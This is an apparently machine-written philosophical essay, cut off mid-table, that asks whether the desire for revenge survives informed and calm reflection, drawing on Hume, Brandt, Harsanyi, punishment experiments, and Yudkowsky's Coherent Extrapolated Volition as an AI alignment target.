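# Does the Desire for Revenge Survive Reflection?

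## What would it mean for a desire for revenge to survive reflection?

Revenge is harming someone in return for an injury, out of resentment at that injury. Wang, Law and colleagues note in *Investigating Relationships Between Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge* that the great majority of people admit to vengeful acts or at least vengeful fantasies. A desire for revenge survives reflection if the person would still want revenge after learning the relevant facts, reasoning about them properly and calming down. Philosophers have mostly asked a different question, whether acts of revenge are ever right. If vengeful desires usually don't survive reflection, they seem to be products of ignorance or temper, and anyone trying to work out what people really want could discount them. If they often survive, harm to wrongdoers is among the things people want on reflection. No experiment can make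 people fully informed and perfectly calm, so all the evidence comes from people who meet these conditions only in part.

In *Hello. My Name is Inigo Montoya*, MacLachlan describes a good test case. Mateo has ruthlessly bullied his colleague Leah for years. Leah sits on an almost evenly split committee that can cut off the money for a project dear to him, and she casts the deciding vote to end its funding. The project has little merit, and she would have voted the same way had she considered that, but she voted as she did because she wanted to hurt Mateo as he had hurt her. He will never learn how anyone voted.

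### One vote, several motives

The same vote could have come from motives other than revenge, and the secrecy helps to tell them apart. Deterrence, which means preventing future wrongs by making people expect punishment, can hardly be Leah's motive, because neither Mateo nor any other office bully will connect the lost funding with the bullying. Self-protection is a better candidate. If the project would have given Mateo a budget and a say over Leah's work, she might vote against it just to keep him away from her, and his transfer to another city would have suited her equally well. Retribution is punishing someone because you think they deserve it, whatever the punishment prevents. A stranger on the committee who had heard the whole story could vote on that ground. Spite doesn't require an offence. A spiteful colleague likes to see others do worse, and would have enjoyed sinking the project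 even if Mateo had wronged no one.

Retribution is the hardest of these to separate from revenge. Stainton (2006), in *Revenge*, takes most of his list of differences from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Revenge is personal, can answer a hurt that was not a wrong, and ideally ends with the avenger enjoying the result. Retribution answers only wrongs, ideally comes from someone with no tie to the case, and should not be enjoyed by the judge. It must also be proportionate, follow a rule that would apply to anyone in similar circumstances, and convey to the offender how wrong the act was. Revenge may do these things but need not.

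Parts of this list are open to dispute. Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, denies that revenge requires pleasure, since the parent of a murdered child may want the killer gone without taking any joy in his suffering. Rosebury defines revenge broadly as any deliberate injury to a person that comes from resentment of an injury that person did. MacLachlan thinks that Leah has only retaliated, because an avenger also wants the target to understand why he suffers. Stainton thinks the best cases of revenge include this understanding, but that revenge doesn't require it.

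The desire for revenge is easier to define than the act. "Vengefulness" here means a desire that someone who did wrong should suffer, held at least partly for its own sake. Leah has this desire whether or not her vote amounts to full revenge. A judge who believes in retribution can have it too, as can a bystander.

Harming someone because he harmed you is not enough to show a desire for revenge. Stainton's example is tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. The player cooperates when her opponent does and defects when he defects. She hurts people for having hurt her, but she does it because the policy gives the best long-run result. Stainton then imagines a hot-blooded player who resents every defection and relishes the prospect of the defector's loss. As long as she acts for the sake of the long-run result, she is still not seeking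 revenge, though she may well have a vengeful desire that doesn't motivate her. Rosebury points out that ordinary speech is laxer and would count a pedantically exact tit-for-tat as revenge, as in the Laurel and Hardy film of that name, where two shopkeepers take turns damaging each other's goods. The two views are closer than they look, because the shopkeepers have no long-run gain in mind. If there were no future rounds, Stainton's player would have no reason to retaliate, but the shopkeepers would carry on.

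Psychologists tend to define revenge more broadly. Wang and colleagues count an act as revenge if the offender has affected the punisher, directly or indirectly, and the punisher responds mainly because she sees the offence as a wrong. A victim who punishes only to prevent another offence could meet both conditions, so evidence that people take revenge in this sense does not by itself show that they are vengeful.

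### Wanting harm for itself

An instrumental desire is a desire for something because of what it will bring about, while a terminal desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that a person who wants to do something only as a means becomes indifferent to it on discovering that it will not produce the result. If Leah wanted the project cancelled only so that Mateo would leave her alone, she would stop wanting it, without a struggle, as soon as she had proof that he would bully her just as much afterwards.

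Proof of that kind does not affect a terminal desire, and Hume's own description of resentment fits one. He wrote that when another person injured him, he often felt a passion that made him desire the other's "evil and punishment", apart from any pleasure or advantage to himself. If Leah's desire is of this sort, she can agree that the cancellation will deter nobody, protect nobody and bring her no lasting satisfaction, and still want it.

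Other kinds of facts can still change Leah's desire. Hume allowed that a passion may rest on a false supposition, as when someone longs for a fruit in the mistaken belief that it tastes excellent. Leah wants the man who tormented her to suffer, and she wants this for its own sake. If she learned that somebody else had sent the anonymous messages that were the worst of the torment, her desire would lose much of its object, even though it was terminal all along. So in the case of revenge, information can correct our ends as well as our means, contrary to the usual shorthand. A terminal desire for revenge doesn't depend on beliefs about what punishment achieves, but it does depend on beliefs about who did what, and whether on purpose.

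Most actual desires for revenge probably mix several motives, and the person who has one may not know what the mix is. A rough test is to take away the reason for one motive and see whether the desire remains. Suppose Mateo has already left his job to work alone abroad, where he can bully no one. If Leah still wants his project to fail, preventing further bullying is not her only motive.

### What reflection changes

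Philosophers who define a person's good by reflection set a demanding standard for it. Murphy (1999) quotes Richard Brandt, who asked which desires would survive repeated confrontation with the facts, and Peter Railton, who asked what a fully informed person free of error would want himself to want. It helps to consider information, reasoning and calm separately, because they can have different effects on Leah's desire for revenge.

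Information about the effects of Leah's vote would show whether it makes her any safer. Information about Mateo could weaken or strengthen her desire. She might learn that his own manager had been threatening him daily, or that he used to boast about making Leah cry. Other information concerns the desire itself, such as how people feel after taking revenge, or why natural selection might have favoured wanting it. This is less directly relevant to Leah, because she could learn where her desire came from without finding a mistake in it.

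Better reasoning starts from what Leah already believes. She may have moved from thinking that Mateo deserves a setback to thinking that the setback will protect her, and careful thought would separate the two claims. She may have lost all sense of proportion, like the man in one of Stainton's examples who responds to a scratch on his car by plotting to destroy the culprit's job, marriage, dog and house. And if she believes that bullies deserve to lose what they care about, then to be consistent, she must accept that she deserves the same if she has bullied anyone. An argument like that can weaken a belief about what people deserve, but it has less force against a bare wish to see Mateo hurt, because someone can have that wish without claiming that any general rule supports it. Hume held that when a passion rests on no false supposition and we choose adequate means to satisfy it, reason can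 neither justify nor condemn it. Anyone who thinks that reason can criticise ends directly will expect more from this part of reflection than Hume did.

The remaining part of reflection is calm. A person is in a hot state when a strong present emotion or urge, such as anger, moves her, and in a cold state when she is free of it. A desire for revenge may persist in a cold state, even though the popular picture ties revenge closely to rage. Hume listed resentment among the passions that can be calm, and he warned against taking a calm passion for a weak one. Once a passion has become a settled principle of action, he thought, it causes little agitation because everything else in the mind has given way to it. Years of bullying could leave Leah in that condition, speaking evenly in committee but determined to hurt the man who bullied her. Stainton and Rosebury both observe that the old saying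 that revenge is a dish best served cold makes sense, which it would not if revenge required present anger. But cooling down takes time, and over time people also forget and become preoccupied with other things, so if Leah's wish has faded a year later, it may be hard to tell whether calm was responsible.

### What might be left afterwards

If Leah goes through all of this, her desire may disappear, perhaps because she finds that she blamed the wrong man. It may weaken, so that she would still be glad to see the project fail but would not stay late for the vote. It may turn into support for deterrence, so that she campaigns for a complaints procedure with real penalties and loses interest in Mateo's funding. It may stay the same. Or it may grow, if the facts are worse than she knew or she had been making excuses for him.

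Leah's turn to deterrence could have three explanations. She may have discovered that safety was all she ever wanted, in which case there was no vengefulness to change. She may have stopped wanting Mateo to suffer and begun to care about future victims. Or her desire to see him suffer may be as strong as ever, and she may have found a more respectable reason to give. Stainton describes a teacher who gives students low marks after they write a letter of protest. The teacher tells herself that the marks will make them work harder, but she actually wants revenge.

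The strength of a desire can also differ from how fully the person endorses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the usual signs of wanting something: the person tends to act to get it, finds the thought of it pleasant, and keeps thinking about it. Several of the theories it surveys treat wanting a thing as distinct from judging it good. Leah could therefore conclude that hurting Mateo is beneath her, wish to be rid of the desire, and still feel pleasure whenever his funding runs into trouble. She would have stopped endorsing the desire, but it need not have weakened. Another person might feel only a faint wish for revenge and endorse it completely. Railton's formula, about what she would want herself to want, discounts the pleasure that Leah disowns, while a theory about what she would want might count it. The evidence is ambiguous in the same way. A survey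 question about what an offender ought to get mainly measures endorsement, a rating of anger measures feeling, and paying money to hurt someone may reflect both.

### Two games and what they measure

Economists and psychologists often study punishment in games for real money, where participants can pay to hurt one another. One of them, the ultimatum game, has two players. The proposer offers the responder part of a fixed amount and keeps the rest if she accepts. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer offers €4 out of €20. By rejecting, the responder gives up €4 to deprive the proposer of €16. Someone who cared only about her own money would accept.

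Many responders still reject unfair offers, and the proposer's loss seems to be much of the reason. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) let proposers choose between an even split and an 80:20 split in their own favour. Responders rejected 33.3 per cent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game. They rejected only 6.5 per cent in a variant called the impunity game, where a responder who rejects loses her own share but the proposer keeps his, even though they reported more anger there. Deterrence cannot easily explain the difference, since proposers learned only their total score, and only after all 48 games. The low figure may not be typical, since some earlier experiments, as Buskens and colleagues acknowledge, found about as many rejections in the impunity game as in the ultimatum game.

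A rejection is still an imperfect sign of vengefulness, because people who dislike inequality or cannot bear to come second also have reason to turn 16:4 into 0:0. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014), 754 adults from one city and 623 students also played a dictator game, in which the recipient has to take whatever the other player gives. Among the people who rejected unequal offers, 70 per cent of the city sample and 72 per cent of the students split the money evenly as dictators, but 17 and 15 per cent, respectively, gave nothing. Those who gave nothing can hardly have been defending fairness, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues attribute their rejections to spite.

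*Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (2017) uses a different test to separate altruistic from spiteful punishers. Of 263 people who rejected unfair offers, 144 also paid to punish in a game where they were third parties, and the paper classes the other 119 as spiteful. That label may be hasty, because a person seeking private revenge would also punish wrongs to herself and ignore wrongs to strangers.

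In the public goods game, the offence harms a group. Each of *N* players starts with a sum *e* and pays some part of it, *c*, into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *M* and divides the result equally, so with total contributions of *C* a player earns *e* − *c* + (*M*/*N*) × *C*. When *M* is greater than 1 but smaller than *N*, each coin paid in raises the group's total earnings but lowers the giver's own. Suppose four players have 20 coins each and the multiplier is 2. If all four pay in everything, each earns 40. If one pays in nothing, the pot of 60 doubles to 120, the three contributors get 30 each, and the free-rider, who kept his 20, has 50. Many versions then allow costly punishment, which means paying to reduce another person's payoff after they behaved badly. If each coin spent removes three, a contributor who spends 5 ends up with 25 and cuts the free-rider to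 35.

With more rounds to come, paying to punish may be a sound investment or a poor one. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people. In the first wave, the chance to punish raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but lowered group earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 stands for no cooperation and 1 for full cooperation. Depending on the version, it raised earnings by as much as 43 per cent or lowered them by as much as 44 per cent. A player who punishes for the good of the group should therefore stop when she learns that hers is one of the harmful versions, and if she keeps paying to punish, she wants something other than the group's good.

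Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, removed deterrence more directly by letting people punish someone who would never find out. Both victims and onlookers often paid to do so, in a small-scale version of Leah's secret vote. But secrecy alone does not rule out that they wanted to even up the earnings.

Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, used six one-off games to try to separate the motives for punishing. In most of the games, another player could steal 20 pence from the participant, who could then pay 10 pence to reduce the thief's money. Each motive should produce a different pattern of choices across the six games. Of 2,010 people in Britain and the United States, 11 fitted the revenge pattern exactly, 265 fitted one of two patterns in which punishment depends on inequality,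 and 873 never punished anyone. Another 816 fitted no pattern.

The figure of 11 is weaker evidence against vengefulness than it seems, because the revenge pattern includes punishing a player even when a computer decided on the theft. A person who wants wrongdoers to suffer would punish only the thefts that someone chose to commit against her. Fifteen people fitted that pattern, which Claessens and colleagues label deterrent, although nobody can deter a stranger in a game they play only once. The two patterns together still cover little more than one person in a hundred. Dislike of inequality is unlikely to explain all of the punishment, since *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* (Marczyk, 2017) found that people did not reliably punish inequality that arose without a cost to anyone.

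Players in such games know all the rules but barely know each other, and losing 20 pence to a stranger is very different from being bullied for years. People who refuse to pay to punish may also still want to punish. Among those who followed the never-punish strategy, 72 per cent said they did not want to pay to reduce anyone's bonus but would have done it for free.

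## How do theories of idealised preferences treat the desire for revenge?

Choices in a laboratory game show what people want at that moment, given their knowledge and mood. Some philosophers and economists instead judge what is good for a person, or what others should help her get, by her idealised preferences. These are what she would want after reflection, which each theory defines in its own way. Such theories filter out mistakes and fits of temper, but none of the best-known ones shows that reflection alone would remove the desire for revenge, and one of them excludes it by a separate rule.

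### Harsanyi's true preferences

John Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, gave a classic definition of idealised preferences in an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Utilitarians want to maximise total utility, and Harsanyi measured a person's utility by her own preferences rather than by her pleasure. Under his principle of "preference autonomy", her own wants are the ultimate test of what is good or bad for her. But people sometimes want things that are plainly bad for them, so he distinguished the manifest preferences shown in their behaviour from their true preferences. A person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

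The condition about state of mind covers only strong emotions that, in Harsanyi's words, "at the moment greatly hinder rational choice". Suppose Leah, who votes to end the funding of Mateo, the man who bullied her, is so angry that she blames him for somebody else's insult. Her anger has hindered her choice, and the condition removes its effects. If her anger only makes her want Mateo to suffer, it is less clear that it has hindered her choice.

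Harsanyi's later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, defines informed preferences more simply, as those a person would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. The definition no longer mentions a state of mind, but his example of a drug addict brings in something similar. After careful reflection, the addict decides he would be better off without the drug, but he seldom resists the urge when it comes. Harsanyi takes the considered decision to be the man's real preference, provided he seems serious about it, for instance because he seeks medical help. If he reflects just as carefully and decides to keep taking the drug, that is his informed preference. In the first case, Harsanyi discounts the urge because the addict himself judges against it, regardless of how strong it is.

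Some people feel a powerful urge for revenge but think, on the whole, that they would do better to drop it. Others have thought about the urge for years and still endorse it. By Harsanyi's standard, only the first group lacks an informed preference for revenge. Intense feeling does not disqualify a judgement. Harsanyi gives the example of Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last, very painful illness because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly. Harsanyi treats that choice as one to respect.

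Harsanyi also required preferences to be genuine. He called a preference spurious if it comes from a compulsion, such as a neurotic's constant hand-washing, or from self-deception, as when people talk themselves into tastes that seem fashionable or sophisticated. A grudge that someone rehearses compulsively might fail this test, but so might some forgiveness. Leah may tell her colleagues, and eventually herself, that she is above wanting Mateo to suffer, because mature people are supposed to say so. If she has deceived herself, Harsanyi would discard her professed goodwill.

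Harsanyi gave little sign of expecting reflection to eliminate resentment. He wrote that people have good reasons to resent a bad teacher, but that it makes no sense to extend the resentment years later to a stranger who has the teacher's accent. Careful thought would therefore remove the resentment toward the stranger, but not necessarily the resentment toward the teacher.

### The ban on antisocial preferences

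After defining true preferences in the 1982 essay, Harsanyi excluded the "clearly antisocial" ones, which he listed as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from social utility, the total that he thought morality should maximise. This excludes most desires for revenge. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of ill will. The person's hostile preferences therefore should not count towards social utility, although the rest of him remains a full member of the moral community.

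Harsanyi's rule excluding malicious preferences would be redundant if reflection removed malice anyway. He did not think it was redundant, and he wrote that the preferences he wanted to exclude may very well be people's true ones. His definition of true preferences allows this, because a sadist can know all the facts, reason flawlessly and choose calmly.

On Harsanyi's account, Leah's true preferences determine what is good for her, while the ban concerns social utility, which determines what other people should help to bring about. The failure of Mateo's project could thus be good for Leah and still give the rest of the committee no reason to vote with her. The ban also has a practical advantage, since Harsanyi conceded that we often lack reliable information about people's true preferences, and with a ban we don't have to guess which grudges would survive reflection.

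One problem with the ban is that it does not come from the avenger's own preferences, which were supposed to be the ultimate criterion of her good. Another is that it needs a criterion for which preferences to exclude, and Harsanyi did not have one. He regarded the ban as a special case of the philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but admitted that Nelson had offered no clear criterion for that distinction, and left the problem for another occasion.

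Third-party punishment shows how much the boundary matters. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* separates spite, envy and malice from altruistic punishment, which it describes as punishing someone for violating a social norm and treats as prosocial. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* instead counts vengefulness as a kind of spite, defining it as intrinsically valuing harm to those who seem to have wronged one or violated some norm, as distinct from punishing them for instrumental reasons. A stranger who pays to punish a thief because he wants thieves to suffer, not to prevent theft, is prosocial by the first classification and spiteful by the second. It is unclear from Harsanyi's word "resentment" whether this man's preference counts.

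The economist Ng would exclude malice for a different reason. He argues that social evaluation should count a person's concern for others, whether altruistic or malicious, only insofar as it affects that person's own welfare. Mateo's welfare is already in the total, and counting Leah's wishes about it would count it again. This approach avoids having to decide which feelings are antisocial, but it excludes a mother's selfless wish for her child's happiness as well as Leah's wish for revenge. And if Leah enjoyed hearing of Mateo's failure, her enjoyment would still count as part of her welfare, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of Harsanyi's ban.

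### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt wanted to criticise desires without assuming any moral view. He imagined a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they can affect what she wants. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would disappear under this treatment and rational if it would remain, but calling a desire rational in this sense does not express approval of it.

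The repetition and vividness matter because a person can know a fact without it affecting what she wants, as many smokers do. Leah knows that Mateo will never learn how she voted, but she may never have connected this with her picture of the vote. In Brandt's procedure, each time she imagines his project collapsing, she also imagines him blaming the economy, and then the next Monday at the office, just like the last. She considers what his own manager has been doing to him. If after many sessions she no longer cares whether the project fails, her desire was irrational by Brandt's standard. If she still wants it to fail, Brandt has no further objection to the desire, however ugly it is.

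Vividness can also strengthen the desire for revenge. Leah may pity Mateo if she pictures his face as he reads the letter, but she may want to hurt him more than ever if she pictures herself crying in the toilets after a meeting. Both facts are relevant, and the outcome could depend on how long she dwells on each. The test also measures what exposure to a fact would cause her to feel, which is not always what the fact gives her reason to feel.

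Brandt restricted the procedure to facts and ruled out the influence of authority, praise and blame, rewards, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. A therapist using the procedure may not tell Leah that revenge is petty, and her desire does not fail the test if it vanishes only because she took a sedative. So Brandt gave calm a smaller role than Harsanyi did in 1982.

Brandt also worried about how desires change over time. Harsanyi replied that a theory can avoid this difficulty by counting only the preferences a person would have now if she were informed. If Leah's wish to hurt Mateo will fade by next spring, that is no reason to discount it today.

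Experimenters usually give people new information only once, for a few minutes. Brandt's test requires repeated, vivid exposure, so a desire to punish that survives such an experiment could still be irrational by his test.

### Fred, Steve and the wish not to hate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used idealised preferences to address what a superintelligent machine should do if its programmers have good reason to distrust their own moral views. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine act on what humanity would want if people had more knowledge, could think more quickly, had matured further together and were "more the people we wished we were". He called what a person would want under these conditions her volition, and held that the machine should act where many people's volitions agree, or cohere.

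In his simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is to have box B, because that is what he would ask for if he knew. Only one belief changes, and Fred's desire for the diamond stays the same.

In a harder example, Fred decides to murder Steve, explaining that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky imagines that we can examine Fred's mind and history and work out how he would develop. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. His wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years, even after he had learned that celestial beings are a myth. We learn from his history that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that his talk of protecting others is a rationalisation.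 If his hatred diminished, he would repudiate the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

Fred lacks a fact about himself, not about Steve. Yudkowsky never supposes that Steve is harmless, so the reason that Fred gives may even be true. When Fred learns that he is acting from hatred, he can no longer reconcile the murder with his belief that hatred is never a reason to kill. That might be enough to stop him, but he would hate Steve as much as before. He stops wanting Steve dead because his hatred is reduced, as we would expect if the desire rests on hatred.

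Fred's horror after we reduce his hatred cannot by itself justify reducing it. If we instead reduced his love for his daughter, he might look back on the nights he spent at her hospital bed as a waste of time, but nobody would conclude that he never really wanted her to recover. Reducing his hatred is justified in this example because Fred himself wants to be rid of it, and the reduced hatred then leads to his horror.

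Yudkowsky compares Fred's regret after such a change to his regret on learning which box held the diamond. The comparison depends on Fred's wish. Opening the right box helps him get what he already wanted, but reducing his hatred changes what he wants, which counts as help only because he wishes for it. This is presumably why Yudkowsky checks that Fred would still have the wish if he stopped believing in celestial beings, since a wish based on a myth would be a poor reason for changing anyone's desires.

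Because Fred is invented, Yudkowsky can stipulate the wish, its growth and the horror. The example shows what his theory implies for a man like Fred, but it isn't evidence of how common such men are. If another Fred thought it right to hate Steve, then by the same reasoning his hatred would remain. Fred's objection to killing out of hatred is also modest, since someone could share it and still hope that Steve loses his job.

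Yudkowsky did not want people to treat one another this way. He classed the conclusion about Fred as a medium-distance volition, one that Fred would accept only after long education and argument. In everyday life, he thought, people should help a friend only in ways the friend would readily agree to, because they are unreliable at predicting what others would come to accept and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for those people's own good. A colleague who secretly changed Leah's vote to match her better self would be interfering in this way.

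### Self-control and talk about the Capulets

Yudkowsky's later restatement, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, drops the part of the formula that mattered most to Fred, the condition that we were more the people we wished we were. It asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control or a better ability to modify themselves. Self-control can serve revenge as well as mercy, since a man who has sworn to ruin his enemy may need it to overcome his pity. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which presents the theory as an account of what is right, concedes that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which other parts.

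In Arbital's example, someone wants revenge on the Capulets, the family from *Romeo and Juliet*, but a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations over time could persuade him to give it up. The talk concerns consequences, so it would work best on a person whose desire was instrumental. Someone with a terminal desire for revenge might decide that the damage to civilisation outweighs it and leave the Capulets alone, but he would still want it.

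Another worry is that learning can change what people want as well as reveal it. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, argues that knowledge can replace a person's goals. It gives the example of someone who tends to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but who defects after studying game theory. She may have found a better way to pursue her aims, or lost one of them. A commenter replied that game theory should change her choice only if it shows her a better way to get what she already wants, and that otherwise she has merely confused herself. By that standard, if an economics course made Leah stop caring whether Mateo suffers, we would have to ask whether it had corrected a mistake or turned her into someone with different interests.

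Another commenter pointed out that we can ask the wiser self what her earlier self should want, rather than what she wants for herself. People recommend films that they have no desire to see again. Similarly, a wiser Leah who had lost all interest in Mateo might still advise the present Leah to vote against him, and a wiser Leah who had kept her grudge might advise her to let it go.

### Yudkowsky's refusal to delete hatred

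Yudkowsky considered and rejected a process that would extrapolate compassion but not hatred, and so would not depend on Fred's wish. He argued that anyone who proposes this has already judged, with a human mind, that compassion is good and hatred bad. If people in general share that judgement, it will emerge from the process anyway, as part of their wish to be better. If they do not, the programmers would be imposing their own morality on everyone else. He added that the restriction would complicate the design, make mistakes more likely, and might exclude something that made more sense than the programmers thought. Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer would raise this last objection to a ban on vengefulness.

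This is the reverse of Harsanyi's policy, and it allows an outcome that his ruled out. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20 per cent of people are nice, care about being nice, or would become nice in the course of extrapolation. The figure was hypothetical, but he pointed out that a fifth of humanity might be enough to account for all the famous acts of kindness that people like to remember. The other 80 per cent would not choose hell for themselves, but they might accept a rule that lets anyone with computing power create innocent beings and torture them. They might also vote to deprive the nice minority of its say. He called this "a real possibility" under his design. His own hunch was that most people do want to be better, but he described that hunch as worthless evidence. As a safeguard, he suggested that the programmers, or a "Last Judge" whom they appoint, might inspect the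 outcome and switch the machine off, but not steer it towards one they preferred.

Even if everyone stayed vengeful, humanity's combined volition might not be. Yudkowsky observed that in many conflicts each side hates the other, so their wishes cancel out, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. If this is right, we couldn't infer from a merciful combined volition whether Leah's desire withstands reflection. But the wishes cancel only if the hatred is mutual. When almost everyone hates the same few people, such as those who murder children, the wishes for harm add up much as loving wishes do. And people who disagree about who the wrongdoers are can still agree that wrongdoers should suffer.

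Some ways of combining wishes would even give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. In one variant of the proposal, a simulated parliament of delegates negotiates on everyone's behalf, and these people's delegates can obtain large concessions just for agreeing to hold back. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) argues that the faults of several such proposals stem from the aim of building an AI that does what a group wants.

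The 20 per cent worry came up again in 2026, in a dispute about individuals. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), a forum post whose title abbreviates the name of Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that the great majority of people, including dictators, would choose a world full of flourishing beings if they could reflect at length and no longer had to fight to stay in power. On this view, much of the apparent evil rulers do is what they must do to keep their position. The post treats revenge as the most serious objection, and grants that some people might use their power to torture their enemies for ever. But it argues that a man who hates Bob can be satisfied with torturing one Bob, or a few thousand enemies, and that few people would go on to create trillions of copies of Bob to torture. The post therefore concedes that vengefulness might well survive reflection, and claims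 only that it would take up a small part of a vast future.

Some commenters thought even this too hopeful. One described a religious zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. If he wants this because he believes that God does, he should stop wanting it on learning that there is no God. But if hell has become part of his picture of a just world, the desire could outlast his belief in God. Another reader, commenting on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), guessed that around 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy when they are not under pressure. Nobody in this exchange had data on what people want after long reflection. Sadism is also a poor guide to the desire for revenge, since many people who would never hurt a stranger want to hurt someone who has wronged them.

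### Is the calm self the real one?

Harsanyi's condition about the state of mind is now often described as preferring a cold state to a hot one. These labels come from work by the psychologist and economist George Loewenstein on how hunger, pain, craving and anger affect choice. Loewenstein argued that people in one state misjudge what they would want in the other. People in a hot state tend to overlook how much it affects what they want, and people in a cold state tend to underestimate how strongly they would feel in a hot one.

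The first error supports Harsanyi, because Leah at her angriest may be wrongly sure that she will always want Mateo ruined. The second is awkward for him, because it suggests that a calm judge of revenge is missing something too.

Critics can go further and object that treating the calm state as the true one assumes the answer. If being calm means being free of anger, and anger is partly a desire to hit back, then requiring calm removes the desire before anyone has asked whether it would survive. Leah may also have learned something from her anger. While angry, she saw how badly Mateo had treated her, but on a quiet Sunday she starts making excuses for him. People can also become calm for bad reasons, including exhaustion and fear. Sen and Williams note in their introduction that a person under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to desire freedom. An employee who no longer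 wants anything done about a bully may be calm for much the same reason, and defenders of considered anger build on cases like hers.

A supporter of Harsanyi can accept much of this. If Leah's anger showed her something, such as how serious the bullying was, that can be part of the information she has when calm. She can reread the messages and recall what she thought when they arrived. When the anger passes, she loses only the urge to hurt Mateo, which is not information about anything.

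This reply works for facts that Leah could write down, but less well for what the humiliation was like. To remember that properly, she may have to feel some of it again. Brandt's requirement that the facts be vivid makes the problem worse, because a vivid memory of years of bullying would make most people angry. Full information and perfect calm may therefore be incompatible, and a theory that requires both needs a rule for which matters more when they conflict.

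Calming down may also weaken the desire for revenge less than either side assumes. The desire can be calm and settled, as Hume saw, and Fred could plan his murder calmly. To remove Fred's desire, Yudkowsky has to reduce Fred's hatred, which is a much larger change than letting his temper cool. Experiments that make people wait before they punish can test only the effect of letting tempers cool.

Another reply to the critics is to let the person decide which of her states to trust. Harsanyi's addict asks for treatment and Fred hopes to stop hating, so no outsider has to declare that calm people are wiser. If Leah regards her anger as an affliction, we can discount it on her authority, but not if she regards it as self-respect. This seems the fairest of the replies, but her answer may depend on her state when she gives it, since she may say that anger makes her stupid when she is calm and that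 calm makes her a coward when she is angry.

Yudkowsky held that the process has to begin with the person as she is now. We can ask what idea of wisdom she would adopt if she knew more, then ask the wiser person the same question, and repeat this until the answers stop changing. That avoids arguing in a circle, but an angry Leah and a calm Leah might end up with different answers. He used the word "muddle" for wishes that contradict each other so that the person will complain whatever she gets. If Leah would regret the vote when calm and regret her mercy when angry, her volition is muddled, and anyone applying the theory should report that rather than choose between her wishes.

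People might also interfere with their own reflection. One commenter on the post about Putin imagined a man who hates Bob and, foreseeing that he might relent, arranges his reflection so that it can never lead him to free Bob from pain. The reader who guessed at the 1 per cent thought most people would find it very odd to lock in their present values like this. That may be true of values in general, but people do swear oaths of vengeance, partly to bind themselves in case they later feel differently.

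Researchers who train AI systems on people's moral judgements face a more practical version of the same difficulty. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues point out that these judgements often shift over time and argue that a system should ideally take account of legitimate changes in moral reasoning, which requires telling them apart from noise. If someone wants an offender punished on Monday but not on Tuesday, she may have reconsidered, or she may only be better rested.

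Some critics would stop looking for true preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not the basic thing to satisfy. They count antisocial preferences among the problems for preference-based approaches. They would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their roles and that everyone with a stake would negotiate and agree on. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also questions whether a machine serves people's values by satisfying their preferences. On an agreement-based view, Leah's desire could survive any amount of reflection without obliging an AI assistant to help her act on it, because Mateo would also have a say in the rules. Harsanyi had also separated what a person truly wants from what others should help her get,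 but he relied on a ban rather than on agreement.

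## Why would natural selection favour a desire for revenge?

A fully informed person would also know where her desires came from. The origin of the desire for revenge is not obvious, because retaliation takes effort, carries risk and doesn't undo the injury. If people who didn't retaliate kept more of their resources and raised more children, the desire should have died out long ago. Most explanations of its survival start from how other people behave when they expect retaliation. The benefit is easy to miss because it consists of offences that never happen, but a simple game can illustrate it.

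### A game of trust

Player A decides whether to trust Player B, a stranger she will meet only once. If she trusts him, he can share the gains or keep them for himself. If he keeps them, she can give up 0.5 of her own payoff to cut his by 2.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A does not trust B | 0 | 0 |
| A trusts, B shares | 1 | 1 |
| A trusts, B grabs, A does nothing | −1 | 2 |
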